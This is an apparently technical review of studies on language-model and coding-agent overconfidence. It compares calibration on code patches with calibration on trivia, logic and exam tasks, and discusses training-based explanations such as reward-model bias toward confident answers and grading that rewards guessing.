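For GPT, the prompt lowered confidence about equally on successes and failures. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on failures, which suggests that the agents had found real bugs. But these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the evidence that the search adds information is promising at best.

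Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that rescaling could provide everything GPT gained from the search. That is right, but the ECE of 0.01 is unimpressive. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, scaling probably moved nearly every estimate close to the overall success rate of 35%, which is the problem Spiess and colleagues describe.

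Even after the bug search, the estimates were less accurate than simply assigning each model's overall success rate to every task. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the overall success rates would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The search also cost $0.52 per task, more than twice the $0.23 for an ordinary review.

The bug search made agreement between models less misleading. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After the bug search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement was a poor guide because the models were overconfident in the same way.

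Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own patches and found that this could not explain the overconfidence. Their February 2026 paper does not cover models released since then.

### Is there a Dunning-Kruger effect in programming?

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) claims that weaker models are more overconfident about programming, and that models are more overconfident in languages they know less well. It tested six models, from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, such as which types of variable begin with a dollar sign in Perl.

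The researchers measured both absolute and relative confidence. For absolute confidence, the model stated a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it chose which of two questions it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into ratings, using methods designed for ranking players in games such as chess, and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

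Relative confidence can show which questions a model rates as easier, but not how many it predicts it will get right. Weak and strong models both have a question at the bottom of the scale and another at the top. The paper reports that relative confidence falls below accuracy for the strongest models and interprets this as possible underconfidence, but a rating that ignores overall ability could produce the same result.

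In the charts, the gap between absolute confidence and accuracy is wide for Mistral and Phi-3 and narrower for GPT-4o. It is also wider for rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than for Python and JavaScript. But regression to the mean, or models giving similar confidence to everything, would also produce these gaps. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical but does not test this.

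Its correlations are weaker evidence for the claim. The main ones relate accuracy to "overestimation", which the text defines as perceived minus actual performance. But the tables label it as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which does not involve accuracy.

The correlations are also positive, so the text says that overestimation is higher for models and languages with better performance. A Dunning-Kruger effect requires it to be higher where performance is worse. The figures therefore either do not measure overconfidence, if the label is right, or contradict the headline claim of a Dunning-Kruger effect, if the text's definition is right.

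The paper's statistics also contain an error. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.775, with a p-value of about 0.00000002, for both the comparison between languages and the comparison between models. That p-value fits 37 languages but is impossible for six models. Six items can appear in 720 orders, so even a perfect match between two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003. A rank correlation of 0.775 among six models would have a p-value of roughly 0.07. The same correlations also appear as the baseline for an experiment with only eight languages, so at least some of these figures are probably copies.

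*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* also reports a correlation of 0.797 between "perceived performance" and a ranking of languages by their use on GitHub, and concludes that models are more overconfident in rarer languages. If models stated higher confidence for rarer languages, regression to the mean could not explain it. But the conclusion depends on whether a higher value in the ranking means a rarer language or a more popular one, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper's charts are consistent with the hard-easy effect, and its statistics do not establish anything beyond that effect.

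### Predicting what a program will do

Developers also ask models to explain code, which requires working out what a program does without running it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, tested six models on this kind of reasoning. The models predicted either whether a particular statement would run for a given input or which statement would run next, and gave a confidence with each answer.

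Wang and colleagues' calibration figures need care because what they call ECE differs from the standard measure. They average the distance between confidence and outcome across all answers, without first sorting the answers into bins. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.32 on this measure. The score can also get worse when calibration improves. For DeepSeek-V3 on the question of whether a statement runs, it rose from 0.143 to 0.181 after Platt scaling, although the paper describes the change as a decrease.

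The study does not list mean confidence or accuracy, but its "performance score" makes it possible to estimate both. This score resembles the skill score, with mean confidence c in place of accuracy, so:

c(1 − c) = Brier score / (1 − performance score)

When GPT-3.5 predicted the next statement, its Brier score was 0.764 and its performance score was −15.122, which gives a mean confidence of about 95%. Platt scaling brings mean confidence close to accuracy, so the same calculation with the rescaled scores gives an accuracy of about 16%. The equations also allow 5% confidence and 84% accuracy, but that is implausible for a chat model. The table's estimates for all six models could be wrong by a point or two.

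| Model | Does it run? Confidence | Does it run? Accuracy | What runs next? Confidence | What runs next? Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 90% | 94% | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% | 95% | 90% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 95% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93% | 83% | 89% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 67% | 95% | 16% |

Mean confidence was between 89% and 98% in every case, while accuracy ranged from 16% to 97%. Four of the six models were close to calibrated on the easier question, but all six were at least 20 percentage points overconfident on the harder one.

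DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had confidence closer to its accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability makes confidence much more reliable. But by the estimates for these two tasks, the models were almost equally confident, so the difference seems to be simply that R1 got more answers right.

Wang and colleagues also tried to induce doubt by telling the model to imagine that its answer was wrong, consider why, and then give a new confidence. When Qwen3 14B judged whether a statement runs, this prompt lowered its mean confidence from about 95% to about 50%. Because about 95% of its answers had been right, the prompt made an almost perfectly calibrated model underconfident by about 45 points.

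## How the results outside software compare with those in code

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, agents that reviewed finished patches were 34 to 55 points overconfident. Most models answering trivia or exam questions appear much less overconfident. The table lists results for which confidence, accuracy and AUROC are all available.

| Task and study | Model | When asked | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | AUROC |
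|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (Xiong and colleagues) | GPT-4 | With the answer | 100% | 93.6% | +6.4 | 0.50 |
| Medical exams (Omar and colleagues) | GPT-4o | With the answer | 63.0% | 73.8% | −10.8 | about 0.60 |
| Trivia (Cash and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | After | 68.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 | 0.65 |
| Trivia (Cash and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | After | 62.2% | 59.8% | +2.4 | 0.48 |
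| Sketches (Cash and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4 | After | 80.4% | 62.5% | +17.9 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Google searches (Ni and colleagues) | GPT-4 | With the answer | 81.1% | 49.0% | +32.1 | 0.59 |
| Sketches (Cash and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | After | 72.1% | 4.7% | +67.4 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Patches (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 70% | 35% | +35 | 0.62 |
| Patches | GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 73% | 35% | +39 | 0.58 |
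| Patches | Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 99% | 22% | +77 | 0.53 |
| Patches | Gemini 3 Pro | After | 77% | 22% | +55 | 0.51 |
| Patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 64% | 27% | +37 | 0.64 |
| Patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 61% | 27% | +34 | 0.55 |

Some entries are approximate. Cash and colleagues' confidence figures are estimates of a total score, while their AUROC comes from confidence in individual answers. Ni and colleagues' figures count "certain" as 100%, and the AUROC for the medical exams is an estimate. Barkan and colleagues show their BigCodeBench averages in a chart, so the table has no row for them.

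Every code row has a gap of at least 34 points, while four of the seven other rows have gaps of 11 points or less in either direction. But accuracy is at most 35% in the code rows, and only one of the other rows is below 49%. A model whose confidence is always 75% would be 15 points underconfident at 90% accuracy and 50 points overconfident at 25%. The gaps could therefore differ this much even if models were equally confident about code and everything else.

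### At similar accuracy

LifeEval seems to show that models become less confident on hard questions. Their mean confidence was 34% when they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, whereas the agents reviewing patches stayed at 61% to 77%. However, the true probability of a correct guess was 9.6%, well below the agents' success rates of 22% to 35%. The LifeEval prompt also states the margin, which indicates how hard the question is.

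Michael and colleagues' logic problems are a better match, because nothing in them indicates how hard they will be for a model. Seven of the 11 models got between 29% and 45% right, with an average of 37%. Their stated confidence ranged from 64% to 90% and averaged 78%. The mean gap was 41 points, compared with 43 for the three agents that reviewed patches. The analysis included only 86 logic problems, so each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

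We can compare more studies if we use results with an accuracy of about one third. Four of the confidence values below are marked "about" because they are estimates from calibration scores.

| Task and study | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, ten questions at a time, in advance (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 36% | 25% | −11 |
| Logic problems (Michael and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 64% | +29 |
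| HotpotQA (Ni and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 32% | 66% | +34 |
| SimpleQA (Chhikara) | GPT-4o | 35% | about 80% | +45 |
| Expert-level chemistry (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 35% | about 84% | +49 |
| Logic problems (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| Logic problems (Michael and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | +55 |
| **Code:** patches, in advance (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | +35 |
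| **Code:** patches, ordinary review (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | +39 |
| **Code:** missing lines (Spiess and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 33% | about 75% | +42 |
| **Code:** which statement runs next (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B | 33% | about 89% | +56 |

The median gap is 45 points outside software and about 40 in code. These results are not a random sample, and two of the four for code come from the same model, so the small difference means little. But they don't suggest that models are more overconfident about code than about other subjects when accuracy is similar.

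Ni et al. and Spiess et al. both tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, which allows a closer comparison. On HotpotQA, the model got 23% of answers right and labeled 78% of them certain, a gap of 55 points. On one set of bug repairs, it got 19% right with a mean stated confidence of about 79%, a gap of about 60 points.

Reviewing a patch also resembles another of Michael and colleagues' tasks, in which models judged ready-made answers. The models' mean confidence was 69%, close to the 70% average of the three agents that reviewed patches. Since 52% of the answers were right but only 28% of the patches were, mean confidence was too high by 17 points for the answers and 43 for the patches. The match is partly luck, because individual models' confidence in the ready-made answers ranged from 54% to 96%.

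### The same model on both kinds of task

When separate studies find different levels of overconfidence in code and in other fields, the difference may come from the prompts or the grading rather than the field. A better comparison gives one model both kinds of task in the same way. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had base models judge their own Python functions with the same true-or-false question they used for trivia and math. The ratings partly separated right answers from wrong ones, on code as well as on the other tasks, but they were token probabilities from base models and so are weak evidence about the percentages a chat assistant writes.

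*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, comes closer to what Barkan and colleagues measured. Qwen2.5 chat models stated their confidence before they began to answer, and the prompt was the same for math, code and factual questions. The table shows two of the models before any extra training.

| Task | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 3B: accuracy | 3B: ECE | 3B: AUROC |
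|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 89% | 0.08 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 79% | 0.18 | 0.67 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 82% | 0.17 | 0.59 | 66% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Python functions (MBPP) | 73% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 43% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 3% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 3% | 0.82 | 0.55 |

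Calibration errors on math and code are similar when accuracy is similar. The 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.18 on MATH-500 and 0.17 on HumanEval, and the 3-billion-parameter model had 0.31 on MATH-500 and 0.33 on MBPP. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, mean confidence was 2 or 3 points higher on code than on math in these pairs, and across the whole table it was 91% to 97% on math, 93% to 100% on code and 82% to 93% on facts. Most of the variation in calibration error therefore comes from differences in accuracy.

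These are small models from 2024, and their results may not hold for current ones. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, but its MBPP result looks like an error. The published ECE is 0.74, but a model with 44% accuracy that is certain of every answer has an ECE of only 0.56. To exceed that, the model would have to be more confident on average in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and the reported AUROC above 0.5 suggests that it wasn't.

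Among the results matched at one third accuracy, only GPT-4o in Xu and colleagues' study was underconfident. It gave its confidence in advance, for ten questions at a time. The Qwen models in the SimpleQA row also gave theirs in advance, but for one question at a time, and it was probably above 80%. So asking in advance does not by itself produce low confidence about obscure facts. GPT-4o's low estimate may be due more to the ten-question format or to the model itself.

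Li and colleagues then trained the models to state better confidences. For each training question, the model made several attempts, and the share that succeeded, p̂, became the target for its stated confidence s:

confidence reward = −(s − p̂)²

After training on code alone, the 7-billion-parameter model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in other fields. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.84 on MATH-500 and from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA. AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence, so the model must have learned something on code that also applied to math and trivia. Training on math alone also raised AUROC on MBPP, a code benchmark, from 0.54 to 0.74.

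Calibration did not always carry over from math to code. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on math raised its ECE on HumanEval from 0.27 to 0.39. The model got 73% of those problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.27 of the final ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, so the training had made the model too doubtful about some of its code.

For larger models, the closest thing to a same-model test comes from combining two studies. Claude Opus 4.5 got 69% of Nel's forecasting questions right with 74% confidence. Its patches succeeded 27% of the time, and the reviewing agent's confidence in them averaged 61%. Accuracy was 42 points lower on patches, but confidence was only 13 points lower. GPT-5.2 had 65% accuracy and 80% confidence on forecasts, while its Codex version had 35% accuracy and 73% confidence on patches. The forecasts had only two possible outcomes, so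 a sensible confidence in the chosen one could not be below 50%. Confidence in a patch can sensibly be lower than that, which makes the small drop in confidence more striking.

### Agents on tasks outside software

Long tasks with tools are now common outside programming too. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) studied agents that answered questions in several steps. The agents called their tools by writing short Python programs, but success depended on the final answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers and agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

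| Questions | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (SimpleQA) | 0.121 | 0.655 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| Expert-level exam (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.656 | 0.614 |

Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was probably about 10%, judging by the researchers' corrected predictions, which had an ECE of only 0.031 and a Brier score of 0.090. When predictions are well calibrated but do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, the Brier score is just below a(1 − a), where a is accuracy. That formula gives 0.09 for an accuracy of 10%. If stated confidence was above accuracy throughout, it therefore averaged about 76%.

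The accuracy of about 10% is close to the 9.6% on LifeEval's hardest questions, where models stated only 34% confidence. Neither task involves programming, yet confidence differed by about 40 points, so the contrast between LifeEval and the patches can't be attributed to code. How difficult the tasks look is a plausible reason, but the models and prompts also differed.

Discrimination can be compared across the two fields using Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the correction these researchers propose. The method computes 48 features from the token probabilities at each step, such as how confidence changes during the task, and trains a simple classifier to predict success from them. With all the features, AUROC on seven sets of non-code tasks ranged from 0.62 to 0.79, with a median of 0.70.

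*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) applied the same method to three coding models working on shell commands, database queries and Python functions. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, again with a median of 0.70. The traces of an agent's work seem about equally informative in the two settings. These results come from a trained predictor, so the agents' own estimates could still be worse in one field.

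A simpler measure, based on average token probability over the whole task, did worse on code. Its median AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 on the three sets of questions in the table above. But the difference could come from model size, because the coding models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues also used much larger ones, including GPT-4.1.

Comparisons between agents also depend on whether a study uses an agent's final, average or lowest confidence during a run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which tests agents on two non-code tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop, distinguishes these three measures. An agent that was unsure at one step but finished confidently could look overconfident by its final confidence and cautious by its lowest.

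### Discrimination and timing

AUROC is a better basis for comparison than the raw gap, because a change in accuracy does not automatically change it. Barkan and colleagues describe their AUROC values on code as comparable to those Cash and colleagues found on trivia and sketches. For stated confidence, the agents answering questions had values of 0.59 to 0.66, and those reviewing patches had values of 0.51 to 0.58. The 95% intervals for two of the patch reviewers, 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, include all three non-code values. These samples are too small to show whether discrimination is worse on code.

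Answering has a less consistent effect on confidence. In Cash and colleagues' last three studies, models' estimates rose after the task in eight of ten combinations of model and task, and fell only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On code patches, confidence rose 3 points after the work for GPT, but fell 3 points for Claude and 22 points for Gemini. Gemini's confidence had started at 99%, so it had almost no room to rise.

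Overconfidence may depend more on who makes the estimate than on the field. Cash and colleagues asked the model that had done the task. So did Barkan and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet models also grew more confident as they worked on code. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent. A fair test would use both methods on coding and non-coding tasks.

### Differences that remain

Most of the apparent extra overconfidence in code disappears when results with similar accuracy are compared. With the same models and prompt, the only remaining difference is the extra 2 or 3 points of confidence in the Qwen models, which is small enough that rounding and chance could explain it.

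Other differences can't be separated from the field. One is the length of the task. If a task has n parts that must all succeed, and their chances are independent, then:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task has 20 independent parts, each with a 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use a similar model to explain why confidence at the last step can be too high. An agent could judge every part of a patch accurately and still overestimate the chance that the whole patch works. But large gaps between confidence and accuracy don't require long tasks, since models also had them on logic problems they answered in a single reply.

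Hidden tests are another difference. A logic problem gives the model all five options, one of which is right, but a coding agent usually has no access to the tests its patch must pass. The patch may fail over a detail missing from the task description, which lowers accuracy without giving the agent a reason to lower its confidence. To measure the effect of such failures, researchers would need people to judge whether the failed patches did what the description asked.

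The models also differ, since most of the non-code results in the tables come from models released before those that wrote the patches. The newest results outside software look better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.36 and 0.65 when they reviewed patches. The better scores combine the effects of newer models, easier marking and probably higher accuracy, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement is due to the field.

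## Explanations from training

At similar accuracy, models are about as overconfident on code as on other tasks, so a good explanation should apply to both. Training could provide one, because a model usually learns about code and everything else in the same process. The usual explanation is that base models are well calibrated and later training makes them overconfident. Researchers disagree about which part of that later training is responsible, and some of their explanations cover only one kind of confidence.

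### Why text prediction can give calibrated probabilities

A base model's training minimizes log loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. Suppose a certain word follows a passage with frequency p, and the model gives it probability q. The expected loss is:

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is zero only when q = p. If the word follows 70% of the time, the loss is 0.61 for a model that assigns it a probability of 70%, 0.76 for one that assigns 90%, and 1.39 for one that assigns 99%.

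Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to whole texts. The texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability might hold 60% of its total probability but make up only 50% of real text. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 equals the difference, here 0.10, so lowering those probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish training with almost no difference. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns a single threshold.

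A calibrated model can still make many errors. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, and a date sampled from those probabilities will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. The model gave each date a suitably low probability, so these errors are not overconfidence. If an assistant gives one of those dates with 90% confidence, that confidence must have another cause.

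Log loss also rewards a model for matching how often statements appear in its training text, whether or not they are true. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point about Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theory, which it generalizes. In that theory, a fact is anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. If most web pages repeat a misconception, log loss favors giving it a high probability.

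The same limit applies to code. The probability a model assigns to a line reflects how often programmers write it in that context, whether or not it contains a bug. Consistent with this, Spiess and colleagues found that token probability predicted whether a model had reproduced the original line better than it predicted whether the code would pass its tests. So the log-loss argument gives little reason to expect calibrated estimates of whether a program works, even from a base model.

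There is good evidence that post-training changes the probabilities models assign to answer letters, as in OpenAI's plots for GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The base models had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The tuned versions had been through all of their developers' post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison which step raised ECE.

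### Reward models that prefer confident answers

The reward model that scores answers in RLHF learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, by minimizing:

loss = −ln σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

R is the reward, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models favor it anyway. They took answers from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, and added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

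Leng and colleagues gave reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in their confidence scores. The models consistently gave more reward to the copy with high confidence, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer. When the researchers attached high confidence scores to the rejected answers and low ones to the preferred answers, the models gave the rejected answers more reward much more often than they had without the scores.

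Identical answers can't differ in quality, so this is strong evidence of a bias. The cause is less clear. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably generalized from something else, such as confident wording.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first trains the reward model further, so that it favors high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning:

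reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence removed, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Stating high confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The professional questions come from four MMLU subjects.

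| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | Professional: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 48.0% | 0.431 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 50.5% | 0.408 |
| RLHF that also asks for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 50.1% | 0.495 |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 50.2% | 0.385 |
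| Adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 48.0% | 0.332 |

According to the paper, ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but ECE fell on all three of these tests. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, mean confidence was 87% to 93% before RLHF and 89% to 94% after. In that case, confidence barely changed, and ECE fell because the model got more answers right.

The bias is clear in the third row, where some of the training prompts included a request for a confidence and the original reward model scored the replies. On the same assumption, mean confidence rose to about 99% or more on all three tests, as expected from a reward for high numbers. A biased reward model can evidently cause severe overconfidence, but its effect on stated confidence seems to depend on whether the training prompts include a request for it.

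The first correction lowered mean confidence to between 87% and 89%, and the second lowered it to about 80%. Both are still far too high for tests on which the model got about half the answers right. Neither correction taught the model to identify its errors, since AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The second correction also gives the model no reason to state intermediate confidence, such as 70%. Its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best choice is 100% when the expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below average.

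If this explanation is right, models should show the same overconfidence in code, because a bias toward confident replies should not depend on the subject. However, none of Leng and colleagues' six test sets contains code. Developers can also reward a model when its code passes tests, and a confident tone doesn't affect whether code passes. The effect should therefore be weaker in a model that learned to program mainly from test results.

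### Raters who dislike hedging

Reward models may learn their bias against expressions of uncertainty from human raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, tuned models, reward models and human ratings to find the source of confident language. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and found that human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

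Raters who cared only about correctness would often choose the more confident answer. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on MMLU questions, 53% of the answers with confident phrases were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. Leng and colleagues compared identical answers, so differences in correctness cannot explain their reward models' preferences in that test, but the models could still have learned to use confidence as a shortcut for judging quality.

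Leaving out a hedge may be enough to make an answer look certain. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw questions about little-known capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's reply, then chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Raters who mark down hedges therefore push a model toward sounding certain, even if they don't reward phrases like "I'm certain".

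The same dislike of hedging should affect replies about code, especially if raters judge a program by reading it. But this explanation is mostly about wording, and on its own it does not predict that an agent asked for a probability will give 73%.

### Preference collapse

Preference training could also distort token probabilities without any bias toward confident language. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that reflected their views would give A 60% of the probability it assigns to the two. Preference training often pushes A's share well above 60%, which researchers call preference collapse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao et al.) proposes that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong.

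Xiao and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.14 and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model on 3,000 such questions with log loss on the correct letter, which lowered ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07. Accuracy rose by one to four points. On a different set of science questions, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069.

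This shows that a small amount of log-loss training can restore calibration, but it does not establish that preference collapse caused the miscalibration. Ordinary temperature scaling also cut the Llama model's ECE, from 0.195 to 0.113, and it would help with overly extreme probabilities whatever their cause. When the models also learned to predict the wording of the questions, their accuracy rose much further, but log loss was not enough to keep them reasonably calibrated without an explicit penalty on calibration error.

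Xiao and colleagues also chose the four models because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which had decent calibration in their tests, so their results can't show how common the problem is.

Preference collapse should also make token probabilities too extreme in code, wherever a model chooses between several plausible continuations. It explains little about the percentages that Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. collected, because a model can output "60%" as its confidence while assigning a 99% probability to the tokens "60".

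### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this overconfidence to how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is p, it scores p points on average by answering and zero by declining. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for declining to answer. They argue that competing on such tests leads developers to produce models that guess. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

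They propose charging t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, the same penalty that Wu and colleagues use, and stating the threshold t in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the stated threshold t. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.) Under this rule, a model would do best on every version of a test by answering exactly when p exceeds t.

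The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it does not directly explain high stated confidence. Right-or-wrong grading gives a guess the same score whether the model adds "I'm 15% sure" or "I'm 95% sure". The paper is also theoretical and does not test whether training under a different rule produces more cautious models.

Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment partly tests the rule in code, because gaining $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure is the same as setting t to 50%. The models turned down many contracts, so a stated penalty can affect decisions. But their average estimates of success stayed above 50%, even though only half the contracts were solvable. The penalty was only in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what effect training with a penalty would have.

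The grading account predicts that coding agents will submit a patch even when it probably doesn't work, just as models guess at birthdays. It does not predict how confident a second agent will be when it reviews the patch. Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on information missing from the prompt, so their account doesn't cover patches that fail because of an unstated requirement.

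### Reinforcement learning on right or wrong

Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages confident guessing, and they add a Brier term to correct it. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the new reward is:

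reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so truthful confidence maximizes the expected reward. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The p² term rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

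Some other scoring rules would lose that second property. If the confidence term were the logarithmic score, a truthful model would expect a reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted version of their reward avoids this with any proper scoring rule that has a bounded penalty, as the Brier score does.

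One study trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. It then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, math, common sense and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
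| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Their results support this on six datasets but not on HotpotQA, where ECE fell. In both cases, the figures are consistent with mean confidence rising from about 93% to nearly 100%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than offset the increase in confidence.

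The right-or-wrong reward seems to have added about 7 points to a confidence level that was already far too high. Why it added anything is unclear, because the training didn't involve stating a confidence. The lack of a penalty for overconfidence better explains why it persists through training than why confidence rises.

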